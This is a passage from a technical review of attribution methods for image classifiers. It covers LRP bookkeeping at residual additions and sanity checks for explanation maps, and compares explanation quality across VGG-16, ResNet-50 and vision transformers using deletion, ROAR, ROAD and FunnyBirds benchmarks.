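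An LRP algorithm published in December 2025 shows how easily the bookkeeping goes wrong. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* describes a residual network that uses images and frequency data computed from a bearing's vibrations to predict when the bearing will fail. The LRP algorithm treats each addition as an explicit layer. It stores activations on the forward pass and divides relevance equally on the backward pass, but the paper mislabels this rule as LRP-0.

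In the printed pseudocode, however, the backward pass immediately adds the two shares back together, before propagating either through its path. It then adds the activation stored at the same layer. With a relevance of 1, a skip value of 3 and a branch value of 2, the shares are 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1, and adding the stored output of 5 gives 6. The formula for activation layers also multiplies relevance by the activation, which changes the total again. The paper's software may differ from the pseudocode, but anyone who implements the pseudocode as printed will get relevance totals that mean little.

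### Checks that a user can run

Comparing the logits before and after merging tests whether the merge worked. They should agree apart from rounding, because merging should leave the network's function unchanged. The network must be in evaluation mode, so that batch normalisation uses its stored statistics.

This check can catch a mistake that causes no error message. Zennit finds layers to merge by looking for neighbours in the module list, which follows the order in which the programmer defined them. If a block defines two convolutions and then their two normalisation layers, the second convolution is next to the first normalisation layer, so Zennit would merge the wrong pair. When the channel numbers match, only the changed logits would reveal the mistake. Users should also avoid saving the model while a canonizer is active, because the file would contain the merged weights.

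One check is to add up the relevance over all channels and positions at each block's input and output. The two sums should be equal. It helps to leave biases out of the denominators, which Zennit allows with a setting, because they otherwise absorb some of the relevance, according to innsight's documentation, *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*. Recording the sum of absolute values as well shows whether large positive and negative scores cancel out in the total.

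| From the last block back to the first | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The total doubles at every block | additions copy relevance |
| The total shrinks gradually | biases or ε absorb relevance |
| The total changes irregularly or switches sign | batch normalisation has no rule |
| The total is steady but the absolute sum grows rapidly | signed division, with scores that don't cancel in the branches |

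Captum can report a "convergence delta", the difference between the output score and the sum of the pixel scores. A nonzero delta shows that relevance was lost or added during propagation, but not in which block.

**One check compares LRP-0 with gradient × input.** The user temporarily sets LRP-0 everywhere, including signed division at the additions and winner-take-all at max-pooling, and starts from the logit. The denominators must include the biases, as in the definition in Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*. The map should then match gradient × input at every pixel. A tiny ε and double precision keep small denominators from distorting the comparison.

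The check can detect errors even when the heatmap looks plausible. In the earlier example with path values of 3 and −1, signed division and gradient × input both give the paths 6 and −2, but copying gives 4 to each.

The biases can be checked in the same backward pass. In a ReLU network with merged batch normalisation, scaling the image and all the biases by the same factor scales the logit by that factor too. It follows that

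f(x) = Σ_i x_i × ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_k b_k × ∂f/∂b_k

where the second sum runs over all the biases in the network. It gives the amount of the logit that LRP-0 leaves in the biases. If the pixel scores and this amount don't add up to the logit, something in the code is wrong.

Passing this check shows that the program connects the layers correctly. The user can then restore the intended rules, which should produce maps that differ from gradient × input.

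### Missing results in published comparisons

These obstacles have left gaps in the research. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) tested a new attribution method against ten others on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They chose the two networks to cover a range of designs, including max-pooling and strides, residual connections and batch normalisation. Their code for LRP and for PatternAttribution, a related method, didn't support skip connections, so they reported results for both on VGG-16 only. Their new method came first in five of six settings (three measures on each network), but the three ResNet-50 rankings didn't include LRP.

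Lee and Millan Arias report that DynamicLRP has a rule for all 339 operations in ResNet-50's computation record, so it can run on that network. However, they tested its faithfulness on VGG16, a vision transformer and two language models, not on ResNet-50. On VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and Zennit 1.69 on a test that blurs pixels in order of relevance, where higher is better. VGG16 has no skip connections, so this result doesn't show how well DynamicLRP divides relevance at the additions in a ResNet.

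The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues tests 11 attribution methods on ResNet-50, but not LRP. They explain that Captum's LRP can't run on their transformers because it rejects some of the modules. Captum would have accepted ResNet-50's modules, but it would not have handled the network's residual additions. For AttnLRP, the method that LXT implements, they left table cells empty wherever the software lacked suitable rules and would have used generic ones instead. Empty cells are more informative here because readers could mistake the effect of generic rules on a score for a weakness of LRP itself.

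## Measured differences in explanation quality between architectures

Four recent studies measured how explanation quality differs between image classifiers, but none tested LRP on a VGG or a ResNet. Two of the four compared VGG-16 with ResNet-50. One found better explanations for VGG-16 and the other for ResNet-50, but they defined a good explanation differently.

### Deleting one patch at a time

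Insertion and deletion scores are poorly suited to comparing networks. They track the class probability, so a more confident network can get a different score for the same ranking of pixels. They also use images with large parts missing, and the probability may drop because such images are unlike anything in the training set, not because important evidence was removed.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed the in-domain single-deletion score to avoid both problems. For each image, the procedure is:

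1. Divide the image into a 4 × 4 grid of patches.
2. Set one patch to zero, run the network and record how far the logit of the correct class falls. Repeat this for all 16 patches.
3. Add up the attribution scores inside each patch.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums. It is 1 if both put the patches in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

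The final score is the average over the ImageNet validation images. Suppose an image has four patches, with logit drops of 4, 2, 1 and 0 and attribution sums of 9, 1, 3 and 0. The map ranks the second and third patches in the wrong order, so the correlation is 0.8. Doubling the network's logits would double the drops but leave their order and the score unchanged.

"In-domain" means that before the test, Hesse and colleagues trained each network for another 30 epochs on images, half of which had one patch missing, so that missing patches were not new to it. They picked the patches at random, so the position of a missing patch contains no information about the class.

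This extra training changed the networks only slightly. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images rose from 76.1% to 76.9% and VGG-16's from 71.6% to 72.1%. The probability of the correct class changed by 0.049 on average for ResNet-50 and by 0.028 for VGG-16, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the two original networks.

| Method on ResNet-50 | Score | Score without the extra training |
|---|---|---|
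| Integrated Gradients, baseline of random pixel values | 0.255 | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 |
| LayerCAM | 0.192 | 0.302 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 |
| Gradient map (absolute values) | 0.127 | 0.183 |
| Gradient × input | 0.070 | 0.056 |

The best of these methods scored about 0.25, so its ranking of the patches was only loosely related to their real effects. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM scored the same, as expected on ResNet-50's last block. Without the extra training, Grad-CAM would have scored highest by a wide margin.

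The signs of the scores matter too. Taking absolute values lowered the best method's score from 0.255 to 0.125.

Two networks with built-in explanations did better, with B-cos ResNet-50 scoring 0.314 and BagNet-33 scoring 0.797. BagNet-33 classifies an image by adding up evidence from small windows, so deleting a patch removes little more than the evidence in and around it. Its accuracy was 68.4%, well below ResNet-50's.

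### VGG-16 against ResNet-50

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared networks that predict people's judgments of an image's authenticity. The networks' Grad-CAM maps for the same image agreed only moderately, and the maps from VGGs differed systematically from the rest, though this doesn't show which maps are better.

Hesse and colleagues found that attribution methods had better single-deletion scores on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. The scores were worst on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them through attention. The ranking of the methods stayed fairly stable across the three networks.

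Hesse and colleagues published this comparison only as a plot. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) repeated the test on all the validation images that each network classified correctly and reported the numbers.

| Map | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.494 | 0.252 | 0.137 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.400 | 0.194 | 0.125 |
| True size of each patch's effect, without its sign | 0.673 | 0.378 | 0.062 |

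The last row is a reference, not an attribution method. Its map shows the absolute change in the logit measured when each patch is deleted. This map can score well below 1 because deleting a patch sometimes raises the logit. For example, if the decreases are 3, 1, 0 and −2, their absolute values are 3, 1, 0 and 2, and the correlation between the two lists is only 0.4.

A map of absolute values can therefore get the size of every effect exactly right and still score low on ResNet-50, and even lower on ViT-B/16. But lost signs can't explain the whole gap between the architectures, because Integrated Gradients keeps its signs and still scored about twice as high on VGG-16 as on ResNet-50.

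The transformer doesn't rank last on every dataset. It ranked first, and VGG16 still beat ResNet-50, when Lei You tested RISE maps on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds that lets researchers remove one body part at a time. The measured correlation was 0.58 on ViT-B/16, 0.45 on VGG16 and 0.12 on ResNet-50, close to the published FunnyBirds results.

The sign of the effects may be part of the reason. On FunnyBirds, the map of unsigned effects scored 0.98 on the transformer and 1.00 on VGG16, so removing a part almost never raised the class score in those models. The same map scored 0.76 on ResNet-50.

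ResNet-50 can also score higher than VGG-16. In another FunnyBirds test, the researcher You measured how well the size of a part's effect under one kind of removal predicted its effect when the gap was filled with inpainting or background texture. The correlation was 0.39 on ResNet-50, 0.31 on VGG-16 and 0.28 on ViT-B/16. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that, for networks that inspect industrial products, measured faithfulness similarly depended on how the test filled removed regions, as well as on the network and the explanation method.

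Hesse and colleagues note that their score doesn't assess the map within a patch. Using smaller patches is impractical, because with 64 patches most methods on ResNet-50 scored between 0 and 0.06. They also note that the score ignores combinations of image parts. If a dog's head and its body are each enough for the network to recognise it, deleting either one barely lowers the logit, so a map that marks both adds little to its score by doing so.

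### Depth, width, batch normalisation and biases

Hesse and colleagues also varied one design choice at a time. They counted a change as an improvement if it raised the score of most attribution methods.

| Change to the network | Effect on the scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From 18 to 50, 101 and 152 layers | fall with depth | 70.6%, 76.9%, 77.9%, 78.8% |
| Wider layers in ResNet-50 | fall for almost all methods | from 76.9% to 78.5% |
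| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | rise for all methods | from 76.9% to 75.1% |
| The remaining biases removed as well | rise further for almost all methods | from 75.1% to 73.3% |

On VGGs, too, the scores fell with depth, and removing batch normalisation and biases raised them for almost all methods. Computing the attribution from the class probability instead of the logit lowered nearly all scores on ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

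Because the networks were trained without batch normalisation, they had learned different functions. Merging batch normalisation away after training leaves the gradients unchanged, so it could not produce the same gain for a gradient method.

Hesse and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from removing batch normalisation's shifts, which act as biases, or from removing the normalisation itself, which may be harmful. The benefit of removing biases has a clearer theoretical basis, because gradient × input maps leave out the biases' contribution to the logit.

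Most of these changes raised accuracy but lowered explanation quality, or the reverse. The more accurate networks in the study tended to have lower best scores. For the same gain in accuracy, adding depth reduced explanation quality more than adding width did.

A later study, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026), partly supports the result on depth. Cedro and Chlebus trained ResNets with 18 to 101 layers and DenseNets with 121 to 201 layers from scratch on two sets of chest X-rays and one set of pet photographs. They used the same settings for all the models, with three random seeds, and measured how well maps from five explanation methods matched the infected area or the animal.

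In most of Cedro and Chlebus's comparisons, more depth did not improve the maps, and smaller networks often matched or beat larger ones. This agrees with Hesse and colleagues that depth doesn't help, but it doesn't show a steady decline. Hesse and colleagues measured faithfulness, while Cedro and Chlebus measured overlap with the marked region. They found that some accurate networks produced maps with almost no precision in locating that region.

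### Explanations during training

The study that favours ResNet-50 is *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026). It compares VGG16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, all trained from scratch on 80-class subsets of ImageNet. For each of three subsets, it uses ten checkpoints per network, saved at different stages of training, which gives 90 models with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. This allows comparisons between architectures at similar accuracy, which are usually not possible in tests on fully trained networks.

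Grad-CAM and CRAFT were applied to each checkpoint. CRAFT breaks the activations of a late layer into recurring patterns, called concepts, which might correspond to a wheel or a patch of fur. It then estimates how much each concept matters to the prediction.

Göller and colleagues conclude that VGG16's explanations are less faithful than those of ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. They base this on two tests of CRAFT, one that removes the most important concepts and measures how the prediction changes, and one that retrains the model without those concepts. Scores on both tests rose with accuracy for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny but stayed low for VGG16.

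The only faithfulness metric used for Grad-CAM was faithfulness correlation, which removes sets of pixels and compares the change in the output with those pixels' attribution. It showed no consistent trend with accuracy for any of the three networks. The finding about faithfulness therefore concerns concepts and gives no reason to think a Grad-CAM map is less faithful on VGG16 than on ResNet50.

The paper's summary doesn't match its results section on two other properties, correctness and sensitivity. Correctness here means that an explanation changes when the researchers randomise the network's weights. Sensitivity is how much the explanation changes when the image changes slightly, so lower is better.

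| Property | Abstract and conclusion | Results section |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | VGG16 is worse than the other two | With CRAFT, VGG16 and ResNet50 are both worse than ConvNeXt-Tiny. Correctness gets worse with training for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, and VGG16 shows no clear trend. |
| Sensitivity | ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny become less sensitive with training | With Grad-CAM, sensitivity rises strongly for VGG16 and ResNet50, and slightly at the end for ConvNeXt-Tiny. With CRAFT, it rises most for ConvNeXt-Tiny. |

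The correctness results also depend on CRAFT alone. For Grad-CAM, the randomisation tests gave values at or near zero for every network. In a footnote, Göller and colleagues attribute these values to a known problem with the tests and conclude that the tests don't suit Grad-CAM.

VGG16's Grad-CAM maps were the most sensitive to small changes in the image, followed by ResNet50's and then ConvNeXt-Tiny's. The order was reversed for CRAFT explanations.

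VGG16 also had the sparsest Grad-CAM maps, with the scores concentrated in the smallest area. The choice of layer may have contributed, because Göller and colleagues computed the maps from the last convolution layer of each network, where VGG16 has the finer grid.

The study describes itself as a first step, limited to particular networks, data and methods. Its three subsets were selected for their wide range of accuracies rather than at random.

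### Whether method rankings carry over

Grad-CAM may be the best explanation method on one network but not on another. Nishankar and colleagues tested this by applying 13 methods to eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 was the only ordinary convolutional network, and the other seven were transformers, some of which included convolutions. The study did not include VGG. Two of the methods require an attention mechanism, so only 11 could be applied to ResNet-50.

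Their main localisation test, the Pointing Game, counts a map as correct if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a map can easily pass by luck. They therefore added a stricter test, which measures the share of the map's total score that lies inside the object's exact outline.

| Map | ResNet-50, peak in box | ResNet-50, share in outline | ViT-B/16, peak in box | ViT-B/16, share in outline |
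|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| *Random map* | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM's score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.98 on the first test to 0.58 on the second. The second test changed both the target (from a box to an outline) and the measure (from one pixel to the whole map), so the figures don't show how much each change contributed to the drop. A random map also scores lower on the second test. Grad-CAM covered 95% of the distance between a random map's score and a perfect score on the first test, and 49% on the second. Part of the shortfall on the second test is unavoidable, because a 7 × 7 grid is too coarse to follow an animal's outline.

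Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights positions separately using higher-order derivatives, had one of the highest scores on ResNet-50. On ViT-B/16, the peak of its heatmap fell inside the box less often than a random pixel would.

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network by the box test and computed the rank correlation for every pair of networks. The mean correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. A method's rank on one network was therefore only weakly related to its rank on another.

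The calculation provides limited evidence about convolutional networks. Only seven of the 28 pairs among the eight networks include ResNet-50, so the mean mostly describes how transformers differ from each other. The box test also barely separates the methods on ResNet-50, where eight of the 11 scored at least 0.92. Differences of one or two hundredths therefore decide much of the ranking, which alone would lower the correlations.

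The faithfulness results were even less informative. Faithfulness correlation, which showed no trend for Grad-CAM in the study by Göller and colleagues, averaged between −0.072 and 0.085 for every combination of method and network. Scores for individual images varied far more than these averages, and there was no statistically significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

The settings may explain this result. Each step changed only 224 of roughly 50,000 pixels, which is probably too few to affect the output much. Nishankar and colleagues also took absolute values of all maps before scoring them, the same operation that halved the best method's score in the single-deletion test. They limit their conclusion to the settings they used.

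The paper acknowledges that its networks range from about 9 to 88 million weights, so the study can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. Results also depend on the software implementation. Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B/16 averaged 1.94 with one implementation and 0.27 with another that used a different target layer.

### Stability during fine-tuning

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that the stability of a network's explanations can't be separated from the method used to produce them. They adapted three networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet50V2, DenseNet201 and InceptionV3, to sort chest X-rays into five classes. InceptionV3 runs filters of several sizes side by side.

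The first phase of training updated only the classifier head, and the second updated all layers. The study then compared each image's explanation maps from the two phases, using the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

The main measure is overlap, the area that both maps mark divided by the area that at least one marks. Another measure is the correlation between the two maps' scores.

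| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When stability was measured by overlap, InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 was the least stable with both methods and in each of the five classes.

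It is not clear that the top two networks swap places, because InceptionV3's whole lead with LayerCAM comes from tuberculosis. That class makes up only 4% of the test images but counts for 53% of each average, because the averages give rare classes more weight. On the other four classes together, DenseNet201 was slightly ahead. When Elangovan and Ting compared results image by image, the two networks were nearly tied with LayerCAM (a gap of 0.019, which they call negligible), but DenseNet201 was clearly ahead with Grad-CAM++ (by 0.127).

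Whether ResNet50V2 ranks last depends on the measure. By correlation, its maps were the most stable of the three with both methods. Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that skip connections let a network rearrange its features more freely during training.

Stable maps are also not necessarily good explanations, because the second phase changed the networks, and an accurate map may have had to change too. InceptionV3's F1 score, a measure of classification performance, rose from 0.767 to 0.965 between the two checkpoints, far more than the other networks' scores, yet its LayerCAM maps overlapped the most. Elangovan and Ting note that their measures assess consistency, not medical correctness. They tested only two explanation methods, both gradient-based.

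### Who measured what

| Study | Networks | What the study measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse and colleagues | VGGs, ResNets, ViT-B/16 and two explainable networks | agreement with single-patch deletions | VGG-16 above ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 last |
| Göller and colleagues | VGG16, ResNet50, ConvNeXt-Tiny | faithfulness, correctness, sensitivity and simplicity during training | VGG16 less faithful with CRAFT, no trend with Grad-CAM |
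| Nishankar and colleagues | ResNet-50 and seven transformers or hybrids | localisation, faithfulness, robustness, sparseness and cost | method rankings carry over weakly |
| Elangovan and Ting | DenseNet201, InceptionV3, ResNet50V2 | change in maps during fine-tuning | order depends on the explanation method |

| Question | Agreement or conflict |
|---|---|
| Does VGG-16 or ResNet-50 have better explanations? | **Conflict.** VGG-16 does in single-patch deletion on ImageNet, and ResNet50 does in the tests of CRAFT. |
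| Do deeper networks have better explanations? | **Agreement that they generally don't.** Hesse and colleagues found a decline, and Cedro and Chlebus found no gain in most comparisons. |
| Do method rankings carry over between architectures? | **Conflict.** They were fairly stable across three networks in the single-deletion test, but only weakly related across eight in the box test. |
| Does faithfulness correlation reveal differences? | **Agreement that it didn't.** It showed no consistent trend with accuracy in one study and didn't separate the methods in the other. |
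| Does one architecture always have the most stable explanations? | **Agreement that none does.** The order changed between Grad-CAM and CRAFT, and between LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. |

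## What comparisons between architectures can and cannot show

Two conditions must hold before a higher gradient × input score on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 can show that VGG-16 is easier to explain. The score must depend only on how well the map matches the network, and the networks must differ only in architecture. Published comparisons rarely meet either condition.

### Confidence changes the score

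Insertion and deletion scores use the class probability, which depends partly on how confident the network is. In a two-class classifier, let the margin be the logit of the predicted class minus the other logit. The probability of the predicted class is then 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)). Suppose that deleting pixels in four steps, most important first, lowers the margin from 4 to 0. A second network is identical except that its logits are half as large, so its margin falls from 2 to 0.

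| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, margin | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| First network, probability | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Second network, margin | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Second network, probability | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The pixel order is the same for both networks, and each deletion removes the same share of the margin. The second network's explanation still appears better because its deletion score is lower, and a lower score counts as better.

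Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't remove the effect of logit scale. If the margin goes through 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 during deletion and 0, 3, 4, 4, 4 during insertion, the mean probabilities differ by 0.24. Halving the logits reduces the difference to 0.19.

Real networks also differ in confidence. Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, the error was 0.20 for a VGG16 and 0.08 for a ResNet50. They reduced the error with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by the same number and never changes the predicted class.

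Because uncalibrated networks are more confident, Scafarto and colleagues rescaled every deletion curve to start at 1. In the example above, rescaling narrows the gap between the two networks from 0.10 to 0.02. A rank correlation, as in the single-deletion score, removes the effect of scale completely. Another approach is to compare only the images that each network classifies most confidently, but Hesse and colleagues warn that these images may not represent the rest.

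Recalibration can also change the map. It had the largest effect on RISE and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a mask that lowers the class score. Both methods use only the network's output scores. For a gradient map of the logit, temperature scaling multiplies every pixel's score by the same factor, so the ranking of pixels stays the same.

### Networks react differently to missing pixels

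In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with a constant value. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified only 0.5% of these images correctly. New ResNet-50s trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% on intact images. The altered images therefore still contained much of the useful information, and the first network failed mainly because they were unlike its training data.

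Unfamiliar images affect some networks more than others. In the single-deletion study, Hesse and colleagues also deleted the most damaging patch from each image, before and after the extra training that made missing patches familiar.

| Network | Accuracy on intact images | Worst patch deleted | Worst patch deleted, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 36.4% | 46.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.9% | 54.0% |
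| ViT-B/16 | 81.4% | 57.9% | 64.6% |

The extra training recovered 12.0 percentage points for ResNet-50, 9.9 for VGG-16 and 6.6 for the transformer. A deletion test on the original networks would have included these points in the drop attributed to lost evidence.

Hooker and colleagues' solution is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, with the average colour.
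3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

Lower accuracy means the map highlighted more of the useful pixels. On ResNet-50, gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, while VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad did much better.

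ROAR is less suitable for comparing architectures. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps. If ResNet-50 is better than VGG-16 at learning from images with pixels removed, its accuracy will stay higher after retraining, so its maps will look worse regardless of their quality.

### Masks can reveal the class

The shape of the deleted area can contain information about the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so ROAR deletes it. But the retrained network can still give the right answer by detecting which side the hole is on. ROAR then gives the map a bad score because accuracy stays high.

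They express this in terms of mutual information I, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the altered image,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is the only part the test should measure. In the left-or-right example, this term is 0 because the pixels add nothing once the mask is known. The second term is 1 bit because the mask reveals the class. The third is 0 because the hole is visible in the altered image. The total is 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

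Rong and colleagues proposed Remove and Debias (ROAD), which fills deleted pixels with noisy values estimated from their neighbours, so that the mask is hard to detect. ROAD requires no retraining and reduces computation by up to 99%.

Both tests also favour blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps without using the network or the image. This blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

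A two-pixel example shows how a score can improve while a map loses all its information. The correct label is the value of the first pixel, but a network may rely on either pixel, and an accurate map marks the one it uses. If the network uses the second pixel, ROAR deletes the pixel marked by the accurate map and leaves the label visible. A map that always marks the first pixel carries no information about which pixel the network uses, but it gets a better score because ROAR then deletes the label every time.

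The bias comes partly from the shape of the deleted area. On photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was deleted, but only 28% when the deleted half was a single random rectangle. Muzellec and colleagues found the opposite without retraining: scattered deletions lowered the deletion score more than a blob did. So if one architecture tends to produce smoother maps than another, the choice of test can determine which one appears to have better explanations.

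### Trained networks differ in more than architecture

VGG-16 has more than five times as many weights as ResNet-50 and is less accurate on ImageNet. Accuracy alone could affect the scores, since the more accurate networks in the single-deletion study tended to score lower.

Model size can affect an explanation method's results even when the design stays the same. Nishankar and colleagues tested two versions of EfficientViT, a transformer with a form of attention that takes less computation. Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box around the object in 70% of images for the version with 9 million weights and in 55% for the version with 24 million.

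The training recipe is another possible cause. According to *EvalAttAI* (2023), networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the image produce maps that look more plausible to people, but researchers disagree on whether these maps are more faithful. A VGG and a ResNet downloaded from different sources may differ in their training without the user knowing.

Matching networks on one property rules out only that property as the cause of differences in how explanation methods behave. Göller and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, but the networks still differed in size and in every architectural component. Elangovan and Ting excluded misclassified images, which kept corrected mistakes from counting as unstable explanations but limited their results to 72% of the test set, probably the easier part.

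A study that compares one VGG with one ResNet can't estimate how much of the difference between them would remain if someone trained both again. Testing 50,000 photographs lets it measure that difference very precisely, but it still has only one network of each kind.

### The same method can have different settings

Grad-CAM on VGG-16's 14 × 14 layer is effectively a different method from Grad-CAM on ResNet-50's 7 × 7 layer. LRP has even more settings that can differ between networks. For the LATEC benchmark in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues used the gamma and epsilon rules on convolutional networks and z-plus on transformers. LRP's rank differed strongly between the two groups. They acknowledge that their changes to LRP affected its performance on transformers, so the difference in rank may come from the rules instead of the architecture.

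Using the same LRP settings for every network is not always fair, because the usual composite was designed for networks like VGG. A study can instead try the same number of settings on each network, choose the best on one set of images and test it on another. The result shows how well LRP can do on each network within the settings searched. Readers can interpret an LRP score on ResNet-50 only if the study also reports which rule it used at the additions, how it treated biases and whether it merged the batch normalisation.

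### Localisation scores assume that the network uses the object

If a network recognises cows by the grass behind them, an accurate map marks the grass and gets a low localisation score. A lower score for ResNet-50 could therefore mean that its maps are worse or that it relies more on the background. Covering the object and then the background, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues did, can help distinguish these possibilities, but the experimenter has to do this for each network.

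Object position can also skew the comparison. Nishankar and colleagues note that any compact map concentrated near the centre has its peak inside the object's box in nearly every image. An architecture could therefore score well on a test of whether the peak falls inside the box because its maps favour the centre.

### Rankings depend on the metric and the setting

LATEC tested 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics on photographs, 3D scans and point clouds. For images, it used ResNet50, EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer, but not VGG. LRP's rank on images depended heavily on the metric. It ranked between 11th and 16th of the 17 methods on ten of the 11 faithfulness metrics. It ranked first on the other faithfulness metric, which checks whether images with similar explanations get the same label, and on all three complexity metrics, which favour maps that mark few pixels.

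Klein and colleagues tested statistically whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank more than random rankings would. For gradient × input, DeepLIFT and two other methods, the metrics did so in only about 27% of cases. *EvalAttAI* reports contradictory results even between insertion and deletion, the two halves of the most common test.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the type of metric fixed and varied the setting in another benchmark, Meta-Rank, described in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They ranked eight methods, including LRP, on convolutional networks such as VGG-19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They measured how accuracy changed as they removed pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant. They then correlated the rankings from different settings and counted correlations above 0.8 as strong.

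| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal | 0 of 9 |

Rankings were much more consistent between checkpoints of the same training run. On a ResNet-18, they hardly changed from epoch 100 to epoch 200. ROAD, designed to make rankings more consistent, produced no strong correlations in a test with two networks, two datasets and both removal orders.

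Gradient × input ranked first overall and LRP ranked fifth. LRP-0 can reproduce gradient × input in a ReLU network, so the gap on such networks must come from LRP's rules or its implementation, not from a basic difference between LRP and gradients.

Klein and colleagues report that rankings typically carry over between architectures, which seems to contradict Duan and colleagues' Meta-Rank results. One likely reason is that Klein and colleagues combined results from many images and settings before ranking the methods, which evens out differences, whereas Duan and colleagues compared individual settings. Klein and colleagues also found two exceptions, LRP and the CAM methods (Grad-CAM and its relatives), which are the methods most affected by the differences between VGG and ResNet.

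### Birds with removable parts

Synthetic images can avoid several of these problems. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The rendering program can remove any part and draw what is behind it, so there is no unnatural hole. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so images with parts removed stay within the training distribution.

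The researchers combined three scores. Completeness tests whether the parts the map marks are enough for the prediction. Correctness works like the single-deletion score but deletes body parts instead of patches. Contrastivity tests whether the map highlights different parts when the user asks about a different species.

Methods that work on any network consistently scored higher on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. This agrees with the same research group's later single-deletion results on ImageNet and extends them to images in which missing parts look natural. The ranking of the methods again differed between networks; RISE and gradient × input, for example, changed rank.

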